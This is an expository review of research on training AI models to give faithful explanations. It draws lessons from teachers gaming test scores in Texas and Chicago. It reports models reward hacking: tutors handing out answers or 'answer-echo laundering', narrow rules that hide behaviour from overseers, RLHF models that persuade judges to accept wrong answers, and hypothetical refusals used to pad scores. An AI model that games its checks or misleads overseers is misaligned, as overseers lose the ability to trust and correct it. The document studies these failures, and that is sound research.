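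In the most successful version of CST, people decided what an honest explanation should look like, and the comprehension test mainly filtered out failed attempts. This is a good way to build a training set, but its success is weaker evidence about what happens when the score alone shapes the explanations, as it would for a hospital model whose developers had no list of possible influences to put in a script. Pure reinforcement learning did improve the score, but more slowly and with worse results on new cues. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) removes the need for a simulator by changing the structure of training instead of the reward, and suggests that developers could combine the two approaches.

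### Do the trained explanations describe the real causes?

A scripted admission might be a habit of phrasing that happens to match the model's behaviour, and a simulator's accuracy can't rule this out. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger evidence in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels based on its behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged the model's behaviour from changing during training, but it changed anyway, so some of the labels became out of date.

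On new questions where the model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it described its new behaviour 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. If it had only memorised the labels, its explanations should have matched its old behaviour. The researchers also copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question to another. When this shifted the model's answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on shared computation.

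Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations instead fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue. These results are encouraging for narrow questions of the form "would your answer change without this hint?", if developers keep the model's behaviour fairly steady.

Free-form explanations of ordinary behaviour have proved harder to train. Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then trained models on thousands of such cases.

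Models trained to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour got much better at it, including on planted hints that had not appeared in their training. Models trained to write explanations produced ones that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often false. A developer who tested only with a weak simulator would have concluded that the explanations had improved.

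Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. A different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour equally well. The disagreement with Guo, Ruis and colleagues may come from the narrower tasks in that study, but nobody has settled it.

### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

There are two ways to make a model match its explanation. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method that can use either. They ask a model how it handles some class of inputs, and separately give it an input from that class. A scoring function φ rates how well the explanation fits the behaviour, and training raises φ by minimising

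loss = λ · (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) · (explanation loss)

The λ in this formula is unrelated to the one in CST. Training changes only the explanations when this λ is 0, only the behaviour when it is 1, and both for values in between.

Their first experiment used imaginary coins. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state the probability. For 40 of the others, it then received a reward based on how well its stated probability p fitted its own flips:

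φ = (h · log p + t · log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The true rate always scores highest, so the model can't gain by shading its report.

Before this training, the model's stated probabilities for the 40 coins fitted its flips worse than stating the average for every coin (R² was −0.23, where 1 is a perfect fit). After training, R² was 0.65 on those coins and 0.64 on the ten remaining coins, which were not used in the reward. The result on those ten was about the same as for a model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins directly. This is clean evidence that rewarding predictability can make a self-report more accurate.

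The result depended on keeping the model's coin flips from changing. The model could reach the highest possible value of φ, which is 0, by producing only heads and stating a probability of 1. Its explanation would then be true, but it would no longer simulate the intended coin. Pres and colleagues prevented this by updating only the explanations and continuing to train the model on samples of its original flips.

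### Rules that fit because they rule out little

In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of sensitive requests, such as those involving discrimination. No formula can score how well such a description fits a response, so Pres and colleagues used a jury of language models to score the fit. They then tested the results in two ways with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

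In one test, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's stated rule. In the other, Gemini read the rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The researchers also measured how often attacks designed to extract harmful content succeeded.

| What training changed | Normalised gain on borderline requests | Refused when the rule implied refusal | Successful attacks |
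|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | Somewhat below 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Examples of the trained rules suggest that the rise from 36% to 92% is a less impressive gain in honesty than it looks. In one case, a user asked the model to screen university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and flag minority candidates who might struggle with traditional values. The untrained model had a rule against promoting discrimination, yet it offered to help. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only giving instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives, or the addresses of public figures.

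The jury's score for this case rose from 0 to 1. The new rule is more truthful than the old one because it no longer includes a false claim about how the model treats minority applicants. But the claim was removed by omitting the topic entirely, so an overseer who read the new rule would not learn how the model treats these applicants.

Narrow rules also make the 92% easier to reach. Gemini was supposed to write requests close to each rule's boundary. But for the rule that the model won't explain how to create a deadly pandemic, it wrote a request for instructions on engineering a highly contagious and lethal virus, which most safety-trained models would refuse whatever their stated rules.

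The 400 borderline requests are better evidence, because they were the same for every model. Gemini predicted about 73% of the responses correctly without any rule, and the gain of 0.81 implies about 95% with the trained rules. Presumably Gemini correctly inferred from the narrow rules that the model would comply with nearly all other requests.

Pres and colleagues had met a worse version of this problem earlier. When they simply rewarded consistency, models tended to report that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict and useless for prediction. Refusing every request and saying so would also have been perfectly consistent. They took several precautions:

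- They grouped requests into broad categories that don't overlap, so that one slogan couldn't cover them all.
- They asked for concrete conditions instead of principles.
- When training changed behaviour, they added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid.
- They replaced a single judge with a jury of eight.

Four jurors had instructions to favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four to reject one. The idea was that jurors would split over a vague rule, since each could read it differently, but would all reach the same verdict on a precise one. A rule had to satisfy most of the jury to score well.

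The jury penalises rules that are open to interpretation, but the rule about suicide and explosives is specific. It is also irrelevant, so jurors of every moral outlook can agree that a response about university admissions doesn't break it. The jurors were instructed to vote no if a rule addressed a different topic from the request, but all eight voted yes. They were the same small model with eight different prompts, so they probably shared its weaknesses.

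A test that asked jurors to predict the response would have been harder to satisfy this way. Pres and colleagues tried one, but the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule implied it. The researchers settled for asking whether the response complied with the rule, which they call their biggest limitation. They suggest that larger judge models might do better.

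The choice of requests also limits the test. Qwen3-8B complied with almost every request, so its jury rarely disagreed even before training, and a vague rule scored as well as a specific one. Its explanations improved little. Testing whether a model refuses what its rule forbids requires training data that includes requests it refuses.

### Gaming the test or helping the overseer?

Training can also raise a prediction score by changing what the model does, even when nobody intends it to. In CST, reasoning can correct a prediction only where the baseline simulator was wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. Giving those cases extra weight therefore teaches the model to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it left the influence of cues roughly unchanged in large models. They warn that higher weights can increase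 that influence, which the simulator's score alone wouldn't reveal.

Subtracting a baseline protects against some changes in behaviour. When Pres and colleagues trained only behaviour, the model became more cautious in conventional ways, which Gemini could predict without reading any rule. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, and the normalised gain fell to −0.29. The model became much safer by one measure, but it also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Judged by the gain alone, this was the worst of the three results.

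The same subtraction favours arbitrary rules. Suppose physicians predict the hospital model's recommendations with 70% accuracy without explanations and 80% with them, a normalised gain of one third. The model then starts recommending a biopsy for every patient over 60, and its explanations state this rule. Physicians who haven't read the explanation don't know the rule and might now be right 65% of the time, while those who have read it are right every time. The normalised gain rises to 1, the maximum, and the explanation is completely true, even though the recommendations no longer depend on the scan.

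This looks like gaming, because the test was meant to measure how well the model explains its judgement, and the model raised its score by judging less. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, which is that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A model that has learned subtle patterns from millions of scans could lose what makes it useful. Performance changed little in their own experiment, where MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original.

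Predictability is also arguably a gain, because an overseer can anticipate what a model will do next if it keeps to its stated rules. Hospitals ask physicians to follow written protocols partly so that colleagues can anticipate and check their decisions, and accept that a protocol is sometimes worse than an expert's judgement. Experts can also review a stated rule once, before it affects any patient. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements and treats faithful reasoning as one form of this consistency. Other researchers worry that any training on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its motives.

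Which view is right in a given case depends on how much accuracy the model loses by becoming more predictable and how many more of its errors the overseer then catches. Suppose the original model is right in 90% of cases, and the physician catches half of its mistakes without overruling any correct recommendations, so that 95% of final decisions are right. If a simpler, more predictable model is right in only 80% of cases, 96% of final decisions would be right if she caught four fifths of its mistakes, but only 92% if she caught three fifths. A prediction test can't distinguish between these two outcomes, because she could predict the simpler model perfectly in both.

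## What happens when teachers, human or AI, are rewarded for test scores?

Schools have long used comprehension scores as incentives. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. He thought they could be good indicators of what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but not once scores become the goal. Campbell's law covers the possibility that the teaching itself gets worse, as well as the problem described by Goodhart's law, that the measure stops tracking the goal.

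### Gains on the rewarded test and on another one

Researchers check whether a rise in scores is real by looking for a second test of the same subject that carries no rewards or penalties. In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how the state evaluated schools, principals and teachers, and in some cases what it paid them. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

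Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that outside staff give to samples of pupils. They measured gains in standard deviations to put both tests on the same scale. For comparison, putting third-graders in small classes instead of large ones raised reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25 standard deviations.

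Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about as much as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade maths, the TAAS gains were also larger than the NAEP gains, but NAEP scores still rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over four years, clearly more than nationally. So at least some of the improvement in maths was probably real.

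The tests also gave different results for the gap between white and black students. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On the TAAS it was about half that size and shrinking, so an official who saw only the TAAS would have concluded that the state was closing the gap.

In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests of maths and science to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. They calculated how well the results agreed, first for individual pupils and then for school averages.

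| Tests compared | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between schools |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers' tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| The TAAS and one of the researchers' tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Two tests normally agree better when scores are averaged over a school, because individual luck cancels out. But a school's average on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) was almost no guide to how its pupils would do on other tests, even though a pupil's own score was still some guide to what that pupil knew. One explanation is that some schools had raised their TAAS scores in ways that didn't raise scores on other tests. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on comprehension tests could find that the score predicts which readers understood an explanation, and miss that it no longer predicts which version of the model readers understand better.

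Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools spent a lot of class time on narrow TAAS preparation, but they don't claim to know the cause. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the tests differ somewhat in what they cover. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that another team at the same research institute had just celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP. Klein and colleagues recommend audit testing, which means giving outside tests from time to time to check the official one.

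Kentucky showed a similar pattern. In a 1998 RAND study, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while its NAEP reading scores had not risen. Kentucky's test relied heavily on written answers, and its designers had hoped it would be worth teaching to, but the richer format didn't prevent this gap.

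An earlier study (Koretz and colleagues, 1991) came closer to an experiment. A large school district had replaced one commercial test with another, and scores fell by about half a school year. Over the next four years, they returned to their previous level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Pupils had apparently learned about as much as before, and teachers had shifted their preparation from the old test to the new one.

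In 1996, Chicago began attaching serious consequences to a standardized test of basic skills. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that 71 elementary schools were on academic probation in the 1996–97 school year, and that their staff were extremely worried about their jobs. Scores rose substantially, but changes in the city's population could have contributed, so Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities. He attributes the gains largely to test-specific skills and to pupils trying harder, and finds no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more back a year, and spent less time on science and social studies.

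### How teachers raise scores

Koretz classifies teachers' responses to a test by whether they produce real learning. The most welcome response is more teaching, which includes longer hours, harder work and better methods. It raises scores on the rewarded test and on any other fair test of the subject. For the hospital's model, the equivalent is an explanation better organised or better suited to the physician reading it.

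Reallocation means moving time from one thing to another. It can be useful if teachers had been neglecting something important that the test covers. It inflates scores when the time comes from material that the test was supposed to represent but leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model describes this case. The hospital's model did the same thing when it dropped warnings to make room for facts on the quiz.

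Teachers can also shift their effort from some pupils to others. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, teachers have an incentive to concentrate on those just below the pass mark. A model rewarded for the share of physicians who pass a quiz might likewise write for those who are close to passing and neglect those who find the subject hardest.

Coaching focuses on incidental features of the test. Texas released the TAAS questions after each use, and each year's version looked much like the last, so teachers could drill pupils on the test's formats and wording. An explaining AI could learn that physicians are always quizzed on a risk as a percentage, and put that percentage in a separate short sentence. A physician would then answer correctly without understanding any better what the risk depends on.

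In Koretz's scheme, cheating produces no learning. Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in Texas and elsewhere. A model can cheat by stating the tested answer, or by altering the test if it has access to the files.

Jacob's findings suggest another response, changing who takes the test, which Koretz's four responses cover less well. A pupil in special education might not count towards the school's average. Similarly, a model allowed to decline difficult cases could raise its average score by sending them back as unsuitable for automated advice. Each refusal might look prudent, and the pattern would show only in a count of refusals over time.

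These responses differ in how easily a second test exposes them. Score gains from coaching or cheating usually do not carry over to a test with different questions. A second test detects reallocation only if it covers what the teacher dropped. NAEP could not have revealed the neglect of science if it had tested only reading and maths.

### Separate tests and ranked pay

The economist Derek Neal argues that much of this comes from using one test for two purposes. A government that wants to track achievement needs scores that mean the same thing each year. Test-makers achieve this by keeping the format stable and repeating some questions, which also makes the test predictable. That does little harm when nothing depends on the scores, but it makes coaching profitable when teachers' pay depends on them. Neal therefore proposes using a stable test without stakes to track progress and a separate,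 different test to set incentives.

The second test doesn't need a stable scale if pay depends only on rank. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Neal work out such a scheme. Each pupil competes with pupils in other schools who began the year at a similar level. If a pupil outscores 14 of 20 such rivals at the end of the year, the pupil's result is 0.7. The teacher's index is the average over the class, and the bonus is proportional to it:

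bonus = rate × average share of matched rivals whom the teacher's pupils outscore

Only the order of the scores matters, so the examiners can use new questions and formats every year without making the results comparable with last year's. Teachers therefore gain little from studying old exams. They also have no pass mark to aim at, because moving any pupil past a rival counts the same. Barlevy and Neal prove that, with the right rate, the contest leads teachers to put an efficient amount of effort into every pupil. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teachers don't collude.

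A developer could copy this fairly directly. For each patient, the model would write several explanations, similar readers would answer previously unused questions, and the reward would depend on how the explanations ranked. Ranking also limits the reward for an extreme score, so an explanation that leaks every answer would get only the reward for first place, however far ahead of the others it is.

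It still gets first place, so training would still favour it. New questions make coaching harder, but they don't prevent an explanation's conclusions from being worded to answer whatever is asked. They also can't cover a hazard that the question writers don't know about. Ranks, moreover, don't measure the overall level of usefulness. If every explanation became less useful at the same pace, the average rank would not change. Neal's proposal therefore needs its other half, the test without stakes.

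### Tutors trained on simulated pupils

TutorRL, a 2025 system, used reinforcement learning to train an AI tutor, rewarding it for how well a simulated student solved a maths problem after the two had discussed it. The student could still see the tutor's words during the test, so the easiest way to raise the score was to give the answer. The developers had to add a penalty for this and balance it against the reward.

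Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to improve the test instead. The title is a term from education research for the trade-off between giving so little help that the student gets stuck and so much that the tutor does the work. Their student was a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that makes real mistakes in maths rather than simulated ones. After a conversation of up to 22 turns, the student attempted a new version of the problem. For example, if the tutor had helped it find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the student might then have to do the same for 34,034. Before the test, the researchers replaced everything the tutor had written with the word "(hidden)", so the student could reread only its own side of the conversation.

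The student makes 16 attempts at the new problem, and the share it gets right is p_post. The researchers have already measured p_pre, the share it gets right without any tutoring. The reward is based on a normalised learning gain:

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre), if p_post is higher than p_pre

gain = p_post − p_pre, otherwise

The first line is the same formula that Mayne and colleagues used for explanations. If a student solves the second problem in 3 of 16 attempts before tutoring and 8 of 16 after, the gain is about 0.38. If the student falls from 3 to 1, the gain is −0.125.

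The tutor receives this reward only if it passes two checks, which another language model judges from the transcript. If it fails either, its reward is −0.2, however much the student learned. The tutor fails the first check if it says something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the second if it gives away the solution by stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or setting out everything but the arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question still counts as giving it away. A positive gain also counts for less if the tutor's turns are too long.

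Macina and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time from their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that hand over the solution | Preferred to a human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
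| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Student can reread the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test repeats the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gains are nearly identical, although without the gates the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often. The 13% in the third row is too low, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty. The researchers had made sure that giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but the tutor still did it. Training removes a habit only if the habit lowers the reward, and the student scored about as well whether it worked out the solution or copied it.

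This test is better than most that researchers have used for explanations, because it uses new questions and hides the tutor's words, but it still could not distinguish teaching from giving away the answer. Part of the reason may be its baseline. The score before tutoring comes from a student that has not worked on anything similar. A student that practised alone would probably improve too, and the test counts that improvement as the tutor's. The results are consistent with this. TutorRL and the model it was built from gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, respectively, and their student still gained 0.13 to 0.14. During development, some tutors learned to fill conversations with empty turns and were rewarded for whatever the student achieved unaided. It would be fairer to subtract the score of a student that had spent as many turns working alone.

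Tutors found another trick during development, which Macina and colleagues call answer-echo laundering. The tutor tells the student the answer and asks the student to repeat it. What the student said remains visible during the test, so the answer does too. The final version of the correctness gate rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should say.

With the full design, the largest tutor (27 billion parameters) raised its student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training. The automatic scorer rated it above human teachers 89% of the time on one set of recorded lessons, up from 82%, but on another set that rate fell from 84% to 82%. The smaller tutors still gave away the solution in 25% to 32% of conversations.

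The trained tutor's teaching changed in ways that weren't explicitly rewarded. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% of its moves to 22%, while explaining fell from 18.5% to 4%. This is good evidence that a reward based on learning can produce sensible teaching, though prompting a model with a good description of the goal had a similar effect. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 what the benchmark measured, its score for intellectual rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The trained tutor scored 0.44 without that description and 0.67 with it.

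The tutor also stopped setting independent work. Good teachers withdraw their support as a student improves, but the benefit comes over several problems. Each training conversation covered only one, so the reward unintentionally discouraged this kind of teaching. Similarly, a teacher judged by end-of-year tests gets no credit for what pupils remember five years later.

These results all come from simulated students and model judges, and the table compares only one training run of each version. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a language model lacks a human learner's limited working memory, emotions and typical misconceptions.

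### The spoiler shortcut on a simulated ward

A medical tutor went wrong in a similar way. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to lead simulated ward rounds, in which the tutor asks questions to guide several student doctors as they discuss a patient. In early experiments, the reward depended partly on whether the group reached the right diagnosis. The tutor learned to announce the diagnosis, which the researchers call the spoiler shortcut. This raised the group's score but took away the students' chance to examine the evidence themselves.

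When the reward favoured a friendly tone, the tutor became reluctant to correct dangerous suggestions. He and colleagues give no figures for how common either behaviour was. They switched to scoring the tutor's questions, its analysis of each student and its medical accuracy against a rubric, with a large penalty for unsafe advice. Because they abandoned the outcome as the main reward, the finished tutor's results provide little evidence about training on what students learn.

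It is also one of the few such tutors that real students have tried. Two hundred medical students used it and rated its quality and their satisfaction at 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 8.42. He and colleagues did not measure what the students learned, which they say would need longer trials. They report that in simulation the tutor corrected 88.5% of planted errors. However, they counted an error as corrected when the simulated student admitted the mistake and revised its view in its next turn, which an agreeable student would do for almost any confident tutor.

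Neither study shows that training a tutor on simulated gains helps people learn. The best-known trial with real pupils used tutors that hadn't been trained on test scores. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 during maths practice. An ordinary chat version raised their practice scores by 48%, but when they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. A second version, instructed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam scores either. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have looked far better than no tutor.

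### Correct answers without recorded progress

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, claim to have found the same kind of gap in the records of working platforms. They looked for interactions in which a student answered correctly but the platform recorded no gain in mastery. They found this in 26.5% of the 340,988 interactions they analysed from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and in 3.1% of those from a second platform, in China. They conclude that the reward hacking they want to prevent can be observed directly in real use.

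The figures don't support this. If a student has to answer several questions correctly before the site raises their level, most correct answers won't raise it, however good the teaching is. A student at the top level can't rise any further. The same pattern would appear in the logs of an exercise site with no trained tutor.

The difference between the platforms may also come from how the researchers defined mastery. For Junyi they used the site's own decisions to move students up or down, but for the second platform they estimated mastery from a running average of correct answers, which rises almost automatically with each correct answer. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the difference to the students, who answered correctly 65% of the time on Junyi and 83% on the other platform. To show gaming, researchers would have to compare similar students on the same site, with and without a tutor trained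 to maximise correct answers, and then test both groups on something else.

Their remedy is to let the tutor choose only topics whose prerequisites the student has mastered, and to limit activity that produces no progress. In simulations based on the two datasets, these restrictions raised the estimated gain in mastery by 18% and 54%. The larger figure deserves some caution because, for the tutor without them, all five reported results on the Chinese data match those from a purely artificial classroom elsewhere in the same work. This suggests that the student records had little influence on those results.

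### A student and an overseer

The comparison between teaching and oversight fails in several places, mainly because a student is supposed to learn a subject while an overseer has to make one decision. A maths tutor that gives the answer has usually failed. But a hospital model wastes the physician's time and puts the patient at risk if it withholds its recommendation, or leaves her to work out that the patient takes a drug that reacts with the treatment. The gate against giving the solution, if applied literally, would penalize the most useful sentence in the explanation.

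Testing on a new problem is also less appropriate. It works in maths because a method that solves one problem should solve the next. But the physician may most need to know something specific to this patient, such as an allergy. A test with a different patient would reward general pharmacology and give no credit for the allergy. It also makes little sense to hide the explanation during the test, since she will have it when she decides.

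The biggest difference is that the physician reads the explanation to decide whether to trust its author, while a pupil doesn't have to decide whether the teacher is right. The teacher also gains nothing by getting a false answer accepted. Macina and colleagues could insist on factual correctness because their judge had the answer to every problem, but at the hospital everyone is still trying to find the correct answer.

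Some of the lessons apply more easily to an overseer who reviews thousands of cases over several years. She is also a student in a sense, and might get better at spotting the model's typical errors, or come to rely on the model so much that she stops looking for them. A reward based only on each separate case would measure neither change, just as the reward in the maths lessons did not measure independent work.

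The danger may also be greater with AI than it was in schools. Teachers in Texas and Chicago had professional standards, colleagues who might notice, and only one class a year to try things out on. Most of them presumably wanted their pupils to learn. A model in training has only the restraints that developers build into the reward, and it can try hundreds of explanations in a single training step. But developers, unlike school districts, can return to an earlier version of the teacher when a separate test shows that the gains were not real.

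## When does the training produce persuasion instead of understanding?

If a model's reward depends on the overseer's approval, a convincing defence of a wrong answer earns as much reward as a convincing explanation of a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They concluded that it does, but critics have since found serious faults in much of the experiment.

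### More approval for the same answers

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that an answer could earn:

- True correctness is what developers want. Establishing it takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training.
- The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, and it is what RLHF actually optimises.

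They suspected that the substitute would share people's weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit it would also fool people.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argues for its choice. In the programming task, the model writes code, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

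For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For programming, a pilot study had found that people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

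The trained models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about a passage, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

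| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people ended up judging less accurately than chance. The false positive rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both rates cover the same questions. Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

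The judges' comments suggest how the trained model misled them. Both it and the original model invented evidence in the reading task, but the original's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's seemed to settle the question. The trained model also quoted real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. The trained model quoted lines from the story to support the wrong answer, aliens, and a judge wrote that it had provided the evidence needed. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted judges that something was wrong.

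In programming, one of the trained model's programs passed all four tests that a judge wrote. The judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

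Spot checks by developers may not reveal the problem, because developers can be persuaded too. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity did little better than chance at detecting it, though a similar classifier had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger.

An appendix reports the results of rewarding true correctness instead. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less. Judges of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, however, nothing rewarded the model for arguing well, so its arguments became unconvincing and judges often chose "not sure". The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correctness avoided most of the persuasion but didn't produce good explanations,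 which matches what Kirchner and colleagues found when they trained a model only to get maths problems right.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and reran part of it. They found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, only the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, so neither could distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one. An appendix to the original study lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't mention the omission.

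The model in training saw little of the passage either. The code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can still learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They also found that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

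They then repaired the version that used general preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the slightly larger Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Their new prompts also described a system that marks which quotations match the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

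With the new model and prompts but most of the passage hidden again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the small fall in accuracy in the original study must have depended on the older model, its prompts, or both.

The rerun included no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking disappeared, but they define it as training reward rising while accuracy falls. The harm in the human study was that people's approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, which that definition doesn't cover. A model can become more accurate overall while getting better at defending the answers it still gets wrong.

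Even so, the gain in accuracy could outweigh that harm. Before training in the original study, about half of the answers were wrong and people accepted 47% of those, so about 23% of all answers were wrong but accepted. After training, the figure was about 35%. Only 28% of the repaired model's answers were wrong. If people accepted 70% of those, as they did with the original trained model, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but accepted, which is lower than before any training.

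The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics didn't rerun this experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect. The programming reward also resembles an incomplete comprehension test, because it checked a small, predictable part of what mattered, and people checked much the same part.

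Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the passage to simulate real judges, who often have no time to check a long document. This followed earlier work on judges who couldn't read the story. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for doing so.

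The reply is reasonable about the reward model, because an overseer who can't check the AI's claims is the case that most needs study. But the judges in the earlier work had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool for verifying quotations. The reply is weaker on why the model in training was given so little of the passage. The hospital's model is given the scan, even if the physician can't interpret it. The original study also presented its method as a standard training pipeline, which is hard to defend for the reading task. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

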